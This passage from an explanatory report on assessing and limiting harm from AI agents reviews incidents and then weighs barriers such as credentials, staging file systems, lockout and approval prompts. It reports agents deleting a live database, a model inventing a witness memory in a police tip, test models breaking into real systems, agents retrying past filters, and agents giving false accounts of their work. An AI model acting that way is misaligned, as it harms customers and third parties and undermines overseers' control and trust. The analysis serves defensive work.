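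Even a careful assessor can set the cap too low. Williams and Yampolskiy allowed $200 for a robot vacuum cleaner because they reasoned that an adversary could knock over furniture or drive it down the stairs. They later added a footnote about a similar robot that got tangled in the hair of someone sleeping on the floor, who needed paramedics to get free. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) notes that classical risk assessment assumes people can identify most ways of failing in advance, which is a poor assumption for language models in open-ended settings.

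Experts can make the same error even when the physics is well understood. In September 2008, an electrical fault at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, released several tonnes of helium into its tunnel. According to *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (Sakharov, 2026), the flow of helium was substantially greater than an earlier risk analysis had assumed for its "maximum credible incident".

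## Checking the estimate against recorded incidents

Recorded incidents can show whether the assumptions behind an estimate are realistic. For the invented firm, the expected loss depended mostly on whether the credential that deletes the live data could also delete the backups. In April 2026 the same question arose at PocketOS, a small company whose software runs reservations, payments and customer records for car rental firms.

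### The PocketOS deletion

Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, described the deletion the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. On Friday 24 April, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing changes. A credential didn't match, and the agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's data. The volume held the live database, and deleting it took nine seconds.

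Accounts differ on how the agent got the credential. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, quotes Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, who described a "rogue customer AI" that someone had granted full permissions. But Crane writes that the agent found the credential in a file, as does Mahmoud Abdelwahab, a Railway engineer, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Crane says that the file was unrelated to the task, and that he had created the credential to manage web addresses and didn't know it could delete anything.

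Crane also complains that Railway offered no narrower kind of credential. Abdelwahab replies that it did, but concedes that the steps for creating a credential didn't make clear which kind to pick, and that this credential had the widest access available. Whoever is right, a list of what Crane meant the credential to do would not have included the deletion.

Several barriers failed together. Crane had given the agent explicit safety rules, and Cursor had its own, but neither set stopped it. Railway's website held deletions for 48 hours so customers could undo them, but the older interface the agent used carried them out at once, without asking for confirmation. The deletion also removed the recent backups from the customer's view. Crane concluded that the newest surviving copy was three months old, and restored that.

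On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping those firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

One barrier that held was the further copies Railway keeps at another site in case of a hardware failure or a disaster. Crane didn't know these copies existed. Once Cooper and Crane were in touch, Railway restored the data within 30 minutes, and Crane announced the recovery on Sunday. PocketOS and its customers had a bad weekend, but they didn't permanently lose three months of bookings.

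For about two days, PocketOS seemed to match the firm in the worked example that had lost its backups too, but it turned out to match the one with separate backups. The two cases differed by a factor of 50. Crane couldn't have known beforehand which one applied, because that depended on a copy his supplier kept for other purposes. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes a developer who was also lucky to be rescued, in that case by Amazon's support staff. Two rescues don't show that hosts usually have a spare copy, and an assessor shouldn't count one that nobody has confirmed.

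Opus 4.6 wasn't weak by the standards of the time. Crane expected critics to tell him to buy a better model, so he stresses that he was already paying for the best one on the market. The deletion needed no skill because it was a single request. The agent did have to look for a working credential, but coding agents routinely read files.

It is harder to decide whether the agent was misaligned or mistaken. When Crane asked it to explain what it had done, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, and that nobody had asked it to delete anything. If that is accurate, losing the live data was a mistake, but deleting anything at all was closer to the overreach that Qu and colleagues measured in coding products. The explanation, which Crane calls a confession, is weak evidence because a model can write a plausible account from the log of its actions whether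 or not the account is true.

### A television season and a failed backup

In October 2026 the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported an apparently worse case. Its sources said that the production company Mastiff had given an AI agent access to the server that held *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality competition, and that the agent had permanently deleted the whole edited season. Örn (2026) summarised the story in *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* and put the loss at many hundreds of days' work. The broadcaster, TV4, confirmed a technical breakdown but said it knew nothing about an AI agent.

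TV4's denial then became firmer. Its programme director, Mia Lindqvist, first said that no AI agent had acted independently, and added that most production companies use AI somewhere in their work. Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*, pointed out that this did not rule out AI involvement. Five days later, Priestley (2026), in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*, reported that TV4 had investigated and found human error and no AI involvement. The trade publication C21Media also reported the denial, in *TV4 blames human error rather than rogue AI for Challenge Sweden delay*.

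Aftonbladet's sources could still be right, but an investigation's stated finding outweighs an unattributed claim. This isn't an established AI incident, so we can't assess whether a model was weak or had a bad objective.

The hazard and the barriers are clear either way. The finished edit was on a server where someone could delete it, and the backup didn't work. The raw footage survived, so editors could cut the season again, and TV4 moved the premiere from 22 November to 2027. If TV4 is right that no AI agent was involved, the incident is a good example of Haddon's test for a necessary cause, because the company lost as much without an agent as the newspaper said it had lost with one.

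### A false tip to the police

Claude Haiku 4.5 comes closest to being a weak AI agent. Haiku is Anthropic's line of small, cheap models, and this version was about nine months old at the time of the incident on 18 July 2026. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had given it the task of "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages". One of the pages concerned an unsolved murder and had a form for sending tips to the Philadelphia police.

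Haiku filled in the form and sent it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reproduces the message from Anthropic's report. In the message, Haiku claimed to recall someone "matching the description" in the area at the time, although the website gave no description.

The danger here was that police readily act on what people tell them. A believable false tip can waste investigators' time or throw suspicion on an innocent person. The bomb threat in Riedl and Desai's example also relies on police readily acting on what they are told.

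Anthropic instructed Haiku never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but didn't rule out submitting forms. Monitoring also failed to alert the police promptly. They learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, more than eleven weeks later, and they called the delay unacceptable. When they searched the site's records, they found that the tip was marked as spam and nobody had forwarded it to an investigator.

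That outcome may be due entirely to the spam filter, not to Haiku's weakness. A stronger model might have written a more convincing tip, but spam filters often react to things other than how convincing a message is.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of unintended action, including submitting a sensitive form on a real website. Anthropic judged the real-world impact of all the cases it had found to be minimal. It attributes most of them to what it calls persistence, in which Claude works around a restriction when it can't finish a task. This explanation doesn't fit the false tip very well, because no restriction was blocking Haiku.

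Haiku may have mistaken the real page for a practice exercise. Or it may have been willing to make up a witness's memory and send it to real police officers to complete the task, which would be misalignment in the broad sense. The tip is consistent with either explanation. Sending it took a few sentences and a click, which required no particular skill.

### Stronger models in real systems

Skill mattered much more in four incidents that Anthropic assessed in September 2026. Its models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In each test, a model was told to retrieve hidden data from a fictional target and that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

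| Model | What it did | How it treated signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and got into a security company's database | Kept insisting that it was in a simulation |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with a name like its target's, copied user data and deleted records | Accepted that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
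| Internal research model | Broke into unrelated accounts | Decided it was on a copy of the internet, then stopped when it realised it wasn't |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | Anthropic had not yet analysed this in depth |

Each run took between about 10 and 34 hours of active work. A model that loses track of its task after an hour could hardly have done the same, so weakness would have protected against this kind of harm, though not against the deletion at PocketOS or the tip in Philadelphia.

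Anthropic also revised its explanation of what had gone wrong. In July it had described three of the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept referring to the real internet as a simulation. Its researchers then restarted the models from various points in the logs and edited the evidence they saw to test whether their actions would change. Stronger hints that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies that saw the same outputs without the earlier context were much more likely to recognise that the system was real.

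Anthropic concluded that the models had been misaligned in two ways: they interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue, and they were reckless about harm to others. But Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often when there were clues that the attack was unauthorised. The internal model's decision to stop may have been luck, since it kept attacking in most of the reruns. Anthropic did not find that any of the models had pursued a goal beyond the assigned task or tried to hide what they had done.

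Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote. The same caution applies to the confession at PocketOS, which nobody is known to have tested in this way.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers a separate case, in which the UK AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 a similar exercise and deliberately left internet access on, as was its standard practice at the time. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations. In these tests and Anthropic's own, the models ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general releases. Anthropic also thinks the behaviour in its four incidents is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out an attack. That seems reasonable for the intrusions, but recklessness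 in pursuit of a task is a more general fault that an office agent could also have.

### Weak systems that did large harm

Much clearer examples of weak systems doing serious harm come from software that isn't an AI agent. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) studied such cases using the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit collection that held more than 1,200 incidents and near misses by late 2025. The researchers first classified over 200 incidents, requiring a direct link between the AI system's behaviour and the harm. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) derived six mechanisms from the patterns and checked them against a random sample of 200 incidents.

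| Mechanism | How the harm comes about | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | Developers build the system to do harm | Apps that make fake nude images of real people |
| Misuse | Users turn a system to harmful ends | Hateful imitations of celebrities' voices |
| Attacks on AI systems | Outsiders interfere with the system | Users getting past ChatGPT's safeguards |
| AI failures | The system makes errors or is biased | A program that miscalculated disabled people's home care |
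| Failures of human oversight | People accept outputs they should reject | Visas cancelled after a faulty check for cheating |
| Integration harm | A working system is in the wrong setting | A shop's search engine promoting vaccine misinformation |

The home care program in Arkansas used questionnaire answers to decide how many hours of help each person should get, and it mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy. Its calculations were wrong for more than 19 per cent of the people in the scheme. Many of them had their hours cut drastically although their needs hadn't changed. They complained, but neither the agency nor the software's supplier found the error until a lawsuit forced them to investigate.

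The visa case began with an English test for immigrants to the United Kingdom. The testing company used voice recognition to find people who had sent someone else to take the test, and over three years the software flagged 97 per cent of the recordings. Two members of staff had to agree before the company declared a result invalid, but it still invalidated more than half of the flagged tests. The government cancelled thousands of visas and began deportations. An assessor who treated the two reviewers as independent barriers would have made the same error as the fuel depots' assessors, because both reviewers knew the software's result and shared a tendency to trust it.

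Both systems did harm because a government acted on their outputs. Neither could plan, hide anything or resist being switched off. Hoffmann concludes that the risk of harm has so far correlated only weakly with how capable a model is. The cases make that plausible, but they don't measure the correlation. Simple systems have been used for longer and in many more places, so they could account for many incidents even if each one were safer than a stronger model in the same job.

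The six mechanisms also include no obvious category for harm caused by an AI agent with a bad objective of its own. Hoffmann counts harm as intentional when a person intended it. Harm from a misaligned AI agent would probably be grouped with ordinary errors under AI failures, the most prominent mechanism in the database. An assessor therefore can't use the classification to determine how often misalignment was the cause.

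### No case combines weakness, a bad objective and large harm

| Case | Was the AI weak? | Misaligned or mistaken? | Did the harmful step need skill? | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | No | Probably mistaken about the live data, but also overreaching | No | About two days' disruption |
| Swedish television season | No AI agent established | Does not apply | No | A finished edit |
| Philadelphia tip | Fairly | Unclear | No | Minimal |
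| Anthropic's four incidents | No | Misaligned | Yes | Intrusions, copied data and deleted records |
| Arkansas and UK visas | Yes | Mistaken | No | Lost care, cancelled visas and deportations |

None of these cases combines a weak model, a bad objective and large harm, so anyone arguing that weak, misaligned AI agents are a serious danger has to rely on cases with only some of these features.

How reassuring the gap is depends on why it exists. The combination may be rare. Companies may also prefer stronger models for work with valuable access, as Crane did. If so, weak models have had few chances to do large harm. They could get more chances even if the models stay the same, because a cheaper model becomes more attractive for a job once someone has shown that a stronger one can do it.

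Misalignment in a weak model could also go unrecognised. Anthropic needed weeks, access to the models' internal workings and many reruns to decide that its incidents involved misalignment and not just confusion. A small firm whose cheap AI agent deletes a folder will restore the folder if it can, call the deletion an error, and get back to work. If the agent had a bad objective, probably nobody would find out.

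### What the record leaves out

The AI Incident Database relies on journalism, and Hoffmann warns that it overrepresents whatever catches the public's attention. Crane's post had more than 6.8 million views within days, but an incident quietly fixed by restoring the previous night's backup would have drawn no attention. Slow harms, such as the effect of AI companions on people's relationships, seldom appear because they don't happen as separate events.

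Incident records can stay wrong after the facts change. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that collects AI incidents from the news. Its entry *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) includes an AI-written summary that lists "significant data loss", although PocketOS got its data back. Adding up such entries would overstate the permanent losses, and counting the Swedish season would add an AI incident that probably never happened.

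Other incidents are missing because the victims don't know about them. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reported that two of the three organisations in the cases Anthropic disclosed in July had not detected the intrusions before Anthropic contacted them. The Philadelphia police hadn't noticed the false tip either. These cases were found because a large developer searched its own logs. When companies download and run small models themselves, there may be nobody searching logs on that scale, which is another reason to expect weak AI agents to be underrepresented in recorded incidents.

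The bias towards dramatic cases can be large enough to mislead an assessor. Suppose a share *q* of all data losses is permanent, and a permanent loss is *k* times as likely to be reported as one that someone reversed. The share of permanent losses among the reports is then

*r* = *kq*/(*kq* + 1 − *q*), which gives *q* = *r*/(*r* + *k*(1 − *r*)).

Zhong and colleagues found that 40 per cent of the reported file losses with a clear outcome were unrecoverable. If permanent losses are ten times as likely to be reported as recoverable ones, the true share is about 6 per cent, and if they are three times as likely, it is about 18 per cent. Nobody has measured this ratio, *k*, so the assessor can't correct for it precisely, but using 40 per cent could make the estimated average loss several times too high.

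Frequency is worse, because nobody knows how many sessions ended without harm. Anthropic's search is a rare exception. It covered about 481 million transcripts, of which a first scan passed 9.2 million to Claude for closer review, and it found no cases as severe beyond the four already known. The figures look very different depending on what one divides by:

| Runs with harmful actions | Out of | Rate |
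|---|---|---|
| 7, across all four incidents | 481 million transcripts of many kinds | 1 in 69 million |
| 6, across the three incidents disclosed in July | 141,000 cybersecurity transcripts with possible internet access | 1 in 23,500 |
| 9, in the UK tests | 43 runs of one exercise with the internet on | 1 in 5 |

The UK figure includes any unsanctioned action that affected real people, so some of the difference may come from a broader definition. Most of it surely comes from opportunity, since in a huge number of the 481 million transcripts the model had no way to reach an outside system and no reason to try. One in 69 million would be a very poor guide for a deployment that gives an AI agent the opportunity every day.

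Public databases don't supply a better denominator. The AI Incident Database lists the PocketOS deletion as incident 1469, which suggests that it had roughly 1,500 entries by the spring of 2026. That total includes incidents of every kind since the database opened in 2020, and a single entry can cover many separate harms. The database added 279 incidents between the start of 2025 and Hoffmann's study that October. A rising total doesn't show that AI is becoming more dangerous per use, because use has been rising too.

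In the worked example, the invented firm would lose its live data an average of 0.2 times a year. If 100,000 firms were in the same position, they would suffer 20,000 such losses a year, far more than all the entries in the database. Either there are far fewer such firms, the estimate is much too high, or hardly any of the losses become public, and we can't tell which from the public record.

The firm's own logs are more useful, if someone checks them for near misses as well as losses. At the assumed rate of 4 unrequested deletion attempts a year, the chance of seeing none is only about 2 per cent, so a year without any would be good evidence that the assumed rate was too high. Going a year without a loss would be very weak evidence, because the firm had an 82 per cent chance of that anyway.

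## Choosing barriers

A firm cannot use tests or incident records to determine exactly how often its AI agent will try something harmful, but it can still choose good barriers because many limit the damage whether attempts are common or rare. Haddon's ten strategies are a useful checklist because they cover the time from before the hazard exists to long after it has done its damage. Runyan and Baker observe that without such a list, people tend to think only of changing behaviour.

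### Ten strategies applied to AI agents

The examples in the middle column are Haddon's own.

| Strategy | Haddon's example | Counterpart for an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Do not create the hazard | Not producing plutonium | Not collecting records the firm doesn't need, or not connecting the agent to them |
| Reduce its amount | Less lead in paint | A cap on what the agent can spend |
| Prevent its release | Bolting a mine's roof | A credential that can't delete anything |
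| Slow or spread the release | Brakes | A delay before a deletion takes effect |
| Separate it in time or space | Isolating people with an infectious disease | A test system with no access to the live one |
| Put a barrier in between | Surgeons' gloves | A staging area that holds the agent's changes until someone accepts them |
| Change its basic qualities | Roadside poles that break away | Payments that the firm can reverse |
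| Make what it could damage more resistant | Immunisation | Backups under another credential |
| Begin to counter the damage | Freeing trapped miners | An alarm for unusual deletions that also cuts off the agent's access |
| Repair and rehabilitate | Rebuilding after a fire | Restoring the data and compensating customers |

Not connecting the agent is probably the most reliable measure here, but it is easy to overlook once people have a connection they like. Runyan and Baker value the first strategy because it makes people ask whether a hazard has to exist at all. For an AI agent, that hazard is often a credential. An agent that only answers questions about orders doesn't need a credential that can change them, and if nobody creates one, the agent can't find it in a stray file.

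A spending cap should limit the total as well as each payment. An agent that can pay at most £20 at a time can still pay out £20,000 in 1,000 payments. With a daily limit of £200, it would have to stop after ten such payments each day.

Delays and separate test systems protect data only if the agent cannot bypass them. PocketOS had both, but its agent used a credential that also gave access to the live system and an interface that skipped the delay.

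Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that acts as a staging area for coding agents. When an agent changes or deletes a file, YoloFS stores the change separately and leaves the original alone. The agent sees the files as if the change had happened, so it can continue working. At the end, the user reviews a list of the changes and either commits or abandons them. The agent can't commit them itself. YoloFS also takes a snapshot after each command, so the agent can undo one bad step without losing the rest of its work.

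In 11 test tasks, a command had a hidden destructive side effect. The agents noticed and reversed the damage in 8. In the other 3, the damage looked to the agent like part of the job, but it stayed in the staging area, where the user could still reject it. On 112 routine tasks, agents with YoloFS succeeded 99 per cent of the time, as often as agents without it, and needed fewer answers from the user.

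The 8 successes depended on the agent choosing to undo the damage, which a misaligned agent might not do. The other 3 cases are a better guide to how staging would work against a misaligned agent, because the protection came from the user's final review. That review doesn't protect a user who commits everything without looking. Staging also can't undo some effects, such as an agent reading a password, but YoloFS can block access to sensitive files until the user decides whether to allow it.

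Backups under another credential cut the invented firm's expected loss by a factor of 50, but someone has to notice that the data are gone before restoring them. The agent's own report is an unreliable way to find out. In the cases where Zhong and colleagues knew how the agent had reacted, it carried on as if nothing had happened in 68 per cent and made false statements about its work in 11 per cent. Users noticed the harm at once in 83 per cent of the cases where their awareness was known. That is encouraging, but the figure may be too high because people can't report losses they never notice.

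### Why the main cause need not decide

Baker and Haddon's rule is to prioritize whatever reduces injuries most, even if it doesn't address the most important cause. They apply the same test to spending: a safety measure that saves one life isn't worth it if the same money could save several, although people often say that saving just one life is enough.

Simple arithmetic shows why the rule makes sense. If a cause accounts for a share *s* of the expected loss, and a measure removes a fraction *e* of the harm from that cause, the measure cuts the total expected loss by *s* × *e*. Suppose a firm's expected loss comes entirely from harmful deletions, 75 per cent of it because its AI agent has a bad objective and 25 per cent because of mistakes. New training that halved the harm from the bad objective would cut the loss by 37.5 per cent. A permissions change that stopped 80 per cent of harmful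 deletions of both kinds would cut it by 80 per cent, without anyone having to work out what caused each deletion.

Limiting the agent's setting can therefore work even when nobody can fix its objective. This matters to most firms, because they buy their models and have little control over how developers train them.

The objective still matters under this rule, because a developer that corrects it can reduce harm in thousands of deployments at once, including those whose owners never set up barriers. A single firm usually can't correct the objective, but it can change its agent's permissions right away.

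### Agents that look for a way round

A more capable AI agent may find a way round a fixed barrier, so the advice to rely on such barriers is strongest for weak agents. Even a weak agent can get past some barriers by trying often enough, though. Suppose a filter recognises 95 per cent of the ways to delete a folder, and an agent tries different ways at random until one works. If the attempts are independent, the chance that it succeeds within *n* attempts is

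1 − 0.95ⁿ.

If each attempt independently has a 5 per cent chance of getting past the filter, an agent has a 23 per cent chance of getting through at least once in five attempts and a 64 per cent chance in twenty. It can do this without understanding the filter, as long as it keeps trying after a refusal, which Anthropic found its models sometimes do when they can't finish a task.

Filters of this kind were a problem in 52 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, because they checked the wording of a command instead of its effect. Repeated attempts are less likely to get past a barrier that acts on the effect. If the agent's account has no permission to delete the folder, the twentieth attempt fails just like the first. The agent would need another credential or a flaw in the system that enforces the permission. Finding and using such a flaw generally takes skill, so a weak agent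 is less likely to do it.

A strong agent may have that skill. The models that broke into outside systems during Anthropic's tests had it. A firm that replaces a weak model with a strong one should therefore treat its existing barriers as untested, even if they have held for years. Some will probably still hold. For example, no agent can reach a backup disk in a locked cupboard unless it persuades somebody to plug the disk in.

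### Protection that works without anyone acting

Haddon called a measure passive if it requires no action from the people it protects, and active if it requires a lot. Purifying a town's water is passive, while telling everyone to boil it is active. He thought public health agencies had consistently found passive measures much more effective, and that passive measures should therefore get priority.

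American attempts to get drivers to wear seat belts support him. Baker and Haddon describe a television campaign that would have cost about $7 million to show nationally. Researchers showed it many times on only one of a community's two television cables, and it did not increase belt use. The reminder buzzer and light in cars from the 1972 model year made no substantial difference either, because most people found ways round them.

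The 1974 models had a starter lock, which kept the car from starting until the people in front had completed a sequence of steps that included handling their belts. In early results, about half the drivers of cars with starter locks wore belts, compared with a quarter of drivers of cars without them. Buyers of new cars may have differed from other drivers in other ways, but a doubling is a large effect. Even so, nearly half the drivers with starter locks were unbelted, which the locks were designed to prevent. Drivers also disliked the locks so much that later in 1974 Congress barred regulators from requiring them. Baker and Haddon preferred airbags, which need nothing from the driver.

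Like the starter lock, an approval prompt for an AI agent prevents anything from happening until a person acts, but the person can act without thinking. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and then surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 48 per cent said they read requests carefully, 34 per cent said they skimmed them, and 21 per cent said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Salerno and colleagues think the true share is probably higher, since people were describing their own behaviour.

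About 77 per cent of the respondents said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 23 per cent said they would never let an agent delete anything. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) notes that people pay less attention to repeated warnings. It also notes that experienced users of Claude Code turn on automatic approval more often, but interrupt the agent more often too. The increase in interruptions is small, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, so it may not make up for the approvals they skip.

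In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Ting Yan tested whether people do better when they can set rules in advance. The 113 participants, none of whom had a professional software background, supervised an imaginary assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or permanently deleting an old timesheet.

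One group decided on every action separately and blocked 60 per cent of the overreaching ones. Another group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money and deleting things, and blocked only about 40 per cent overall. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and, when asked, approved 67 per cent of the overreaching actions.

The percentages don't show how often people would approve real damage. No real money or files were at stake, some of the overreach was arguably helpful, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight, and Yan recruited extra people for the group with rules after the random assignment had ended. But the "never" rules blocked all 31 of the overreaching actions they covered, without anyone having to pay attention at the time. People had chosen this passive protection for only 16 of the 140 rules.

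### Locks and warning tags

Factories have a well-developed procedure, called lockout and tagout, for keeping a hazard from being released at the wrong moment. Before workers reach into a machine to repair it or clear a jam, they tell the people who use it, shut it down, disconnect its power at a switch or valve, and padlock that switch or valve. They then release any energy stored in the machine, such as pressure in a pipe or a raised weight, and try to start it to check that it has no power. Where several people work on a machine, each adds a personal lock and keeps the key, so nobody can restart the machine until everyone has finished.

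Tagout puts a warning label on a switch instead of a lock. People can still ignore the warning and touch the switch. US workplace rules generally require a lock where the equipment can take one.

An instruction to an AI agent is like a tag. In 56 of the reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, the agent did not follow an explicit instruction. In 28 of those, the software had shortened the record of a long session and dropped the instruction from the material the model was working from. A better model might follow more of the instructions it can see, but it can't follow one that has been dropped. Removing a permission is more like a lock, as long as the agent can't restore it.

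The other steps have counterparts too. Someone who removes an agent's access should also cancel its queued tasks and close its open sessions, since these can keep running afterward, much as pressure can remain in a pipe after a machine is switched off. Trying to start the machine corresponds to attempting a harmless action with the agent's account and checking that the system refuses it.

Lockout works for a machine that can stand idle during a repair, but an AI agent needs most of its permissions to do its job. It rarely needs the most dangerous ones, so a firm can keep those locked by default and let a named person unlock them for an hour when a task requires it.

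### Official guidance

In May 2026, six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States issued joint advice on AI agents, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). According to a summary by the Australian agency, ASD's ACSC (2026), organisations should deploy agents in stages, limit them to low-risk tasks and strictly control their privileges. CISA (2026), one of the two US agencies, adds that agents should not have broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. Cybersecurity Dive quotes a passage advising organisations to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains" until security practices and tests mature.

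Most of this is close to Haddon's approach, since it limits what an agent can release and doesn't depend on knowing its objective. The agencies also want a person to approve any action where an error could do serious damage, such as resetting a system or deleting critical records. Asking about only these few actions should reduce the reviewer's fatigue. Still, the testers in Anthropic's experiment missed most of the dangerous commands even early in a session, when they had seen few requests. Approval is therefore better as an addition to reversible deletion than as a replacement for it.

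Nine agencies had already published advice on industrial control in CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). Operational technology means the computers that run physical equipment, such as pumps and power lines. The risks they name include that a model of an industrial process may drift over time and that AI may lead to safety processes being bypassed. Drift creates the kind of mismatch between model and process that Leveson finds behind many accidents.

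The oil and gas industry has long experience of managing such barriers. Ringstad, Fernandes and Ludvigsen (2025), who all work at the Norwegian energy company Equinor, describe in *Artificial Intelligence and Major Accident Risk* how the company divides barriers into technical barriers, which are engineered systems, and operational barriers, which are safety-critical tasks that people perform. Technical barriers should be as independent of other systems as is practical, so that one failure doesn't disable several of them. By that standard, an AI agent that runs a pump should not also control the valve that shuts it off.

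Ringstad and colleagues criticise other approaches to AI risk for relying too heavily on people as the last barrier. They also consider using AI itself as a barrier, for example to shut down equipment in an emergency. Industrial records contain plenty of data on normal operation but very little on accidents, so a model trained on them may fail to recognise an emergency. They propose a framework but don't report a trial of it, so we can't tell from their paper how much safer a plant would become.

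### What barriers cost

The main drawback of barriers is that they make an agent less useful. In Yan's experiment, people who had to allow or deny each of the 18 actions spent an average of 142 seconds in total, or about 8 seconds per action. At that pace, an agent that asks for approval 200 times a day would take up 26 minutes of somebody's time. One practitioner Salerno and colleagues interviewed complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster.

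A barrier that interferes with people's work too often may protect nothing, because people switch it off. Zhong and colleagues found that sandboxes, which confine an agent's commands to certain files, sometimes stopped programmers from testing or building their software. One user turned off a protection against deletion so that an agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90 per cent of the project. If a strict barrier stops 99 per cent of harmful actions but is switched off 30 per cent of the time, it stops about 69 per cent of them. A looser barrier that stops 90 per cent and is always left on is more effective.

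Some strategies work against each other. Backups make customers' records harder to lose, but they also increase the amount of the hazard, because each one is another copy that somebody could leak. Delaying deletion means keeping information that a customer may have asked the firm to erase. An assessor has to decide which harm would be worse for the particular data.

These costs are often easier to accept with a weak AI agent, because its work is usually worth less, so the firm gives up less by restricting it. The exception is a cheap model that handles thousands of small tasks a day. Asking a person about each one could cost more than the agent saves, so the firm would need automatic caps and permissions.

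### Signs that a barrier is failing

It is hard to tell from the approval rate alone whether staff are approving requests out of habit. If only one request in 1,000 is bad, a perfectly careful person will approve 99.9 per cent, so the 93 per cent approval rate that Salerno and colleagues cite for Claude Code does not necessarily mean people were careless. Response times are a better clue, since nobody can read a long command in half a second. The most direct check is to occasionally insert harmless dummy requests that look clearly dangerous, and count how often staff stop them.

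An untested backup can fail without anyone noticing, because nothing in the firm's daily work depends on it. The backup of the Swedish television season turned out not to work only when somebody needed it. Testing more often shortens the time a fault can stay hidden. If a backup breaks at random, about *λ* times a year, and staff test it every *T* years and repair whatever they find, it is out of order for a share of the time equal to roughly

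*λT*/2,

as long as *λT* is small. For a backup that breaks once in four years on average, a yearly test leaves it broken about 12 per cent of the time, and a monthly test about 1 per cent. The test has to be a real restoration, ideally by the people who would do it in an emergency, because a message that a backup has finished doesn't prove that anyone can read it.

Permissions tend to grow because each extension looks reasonable at the time. At least one coding product lets a user approve a command and every later command of the same kind with a single click, so a decision made when tired can become a lasting permission. Salerno and colleagues advise designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, since they may only reflect fatigue. In their survey, 57 per cent of respondents were more willing to grant permissions to a tool or vendor they trusted from experience or reputation.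 But a good record with read-only access is weak evidence about what an agent will do once it can delete things. A firm can slow the growth by giving every permission an expiry date, so that somebody has to ask for it again.
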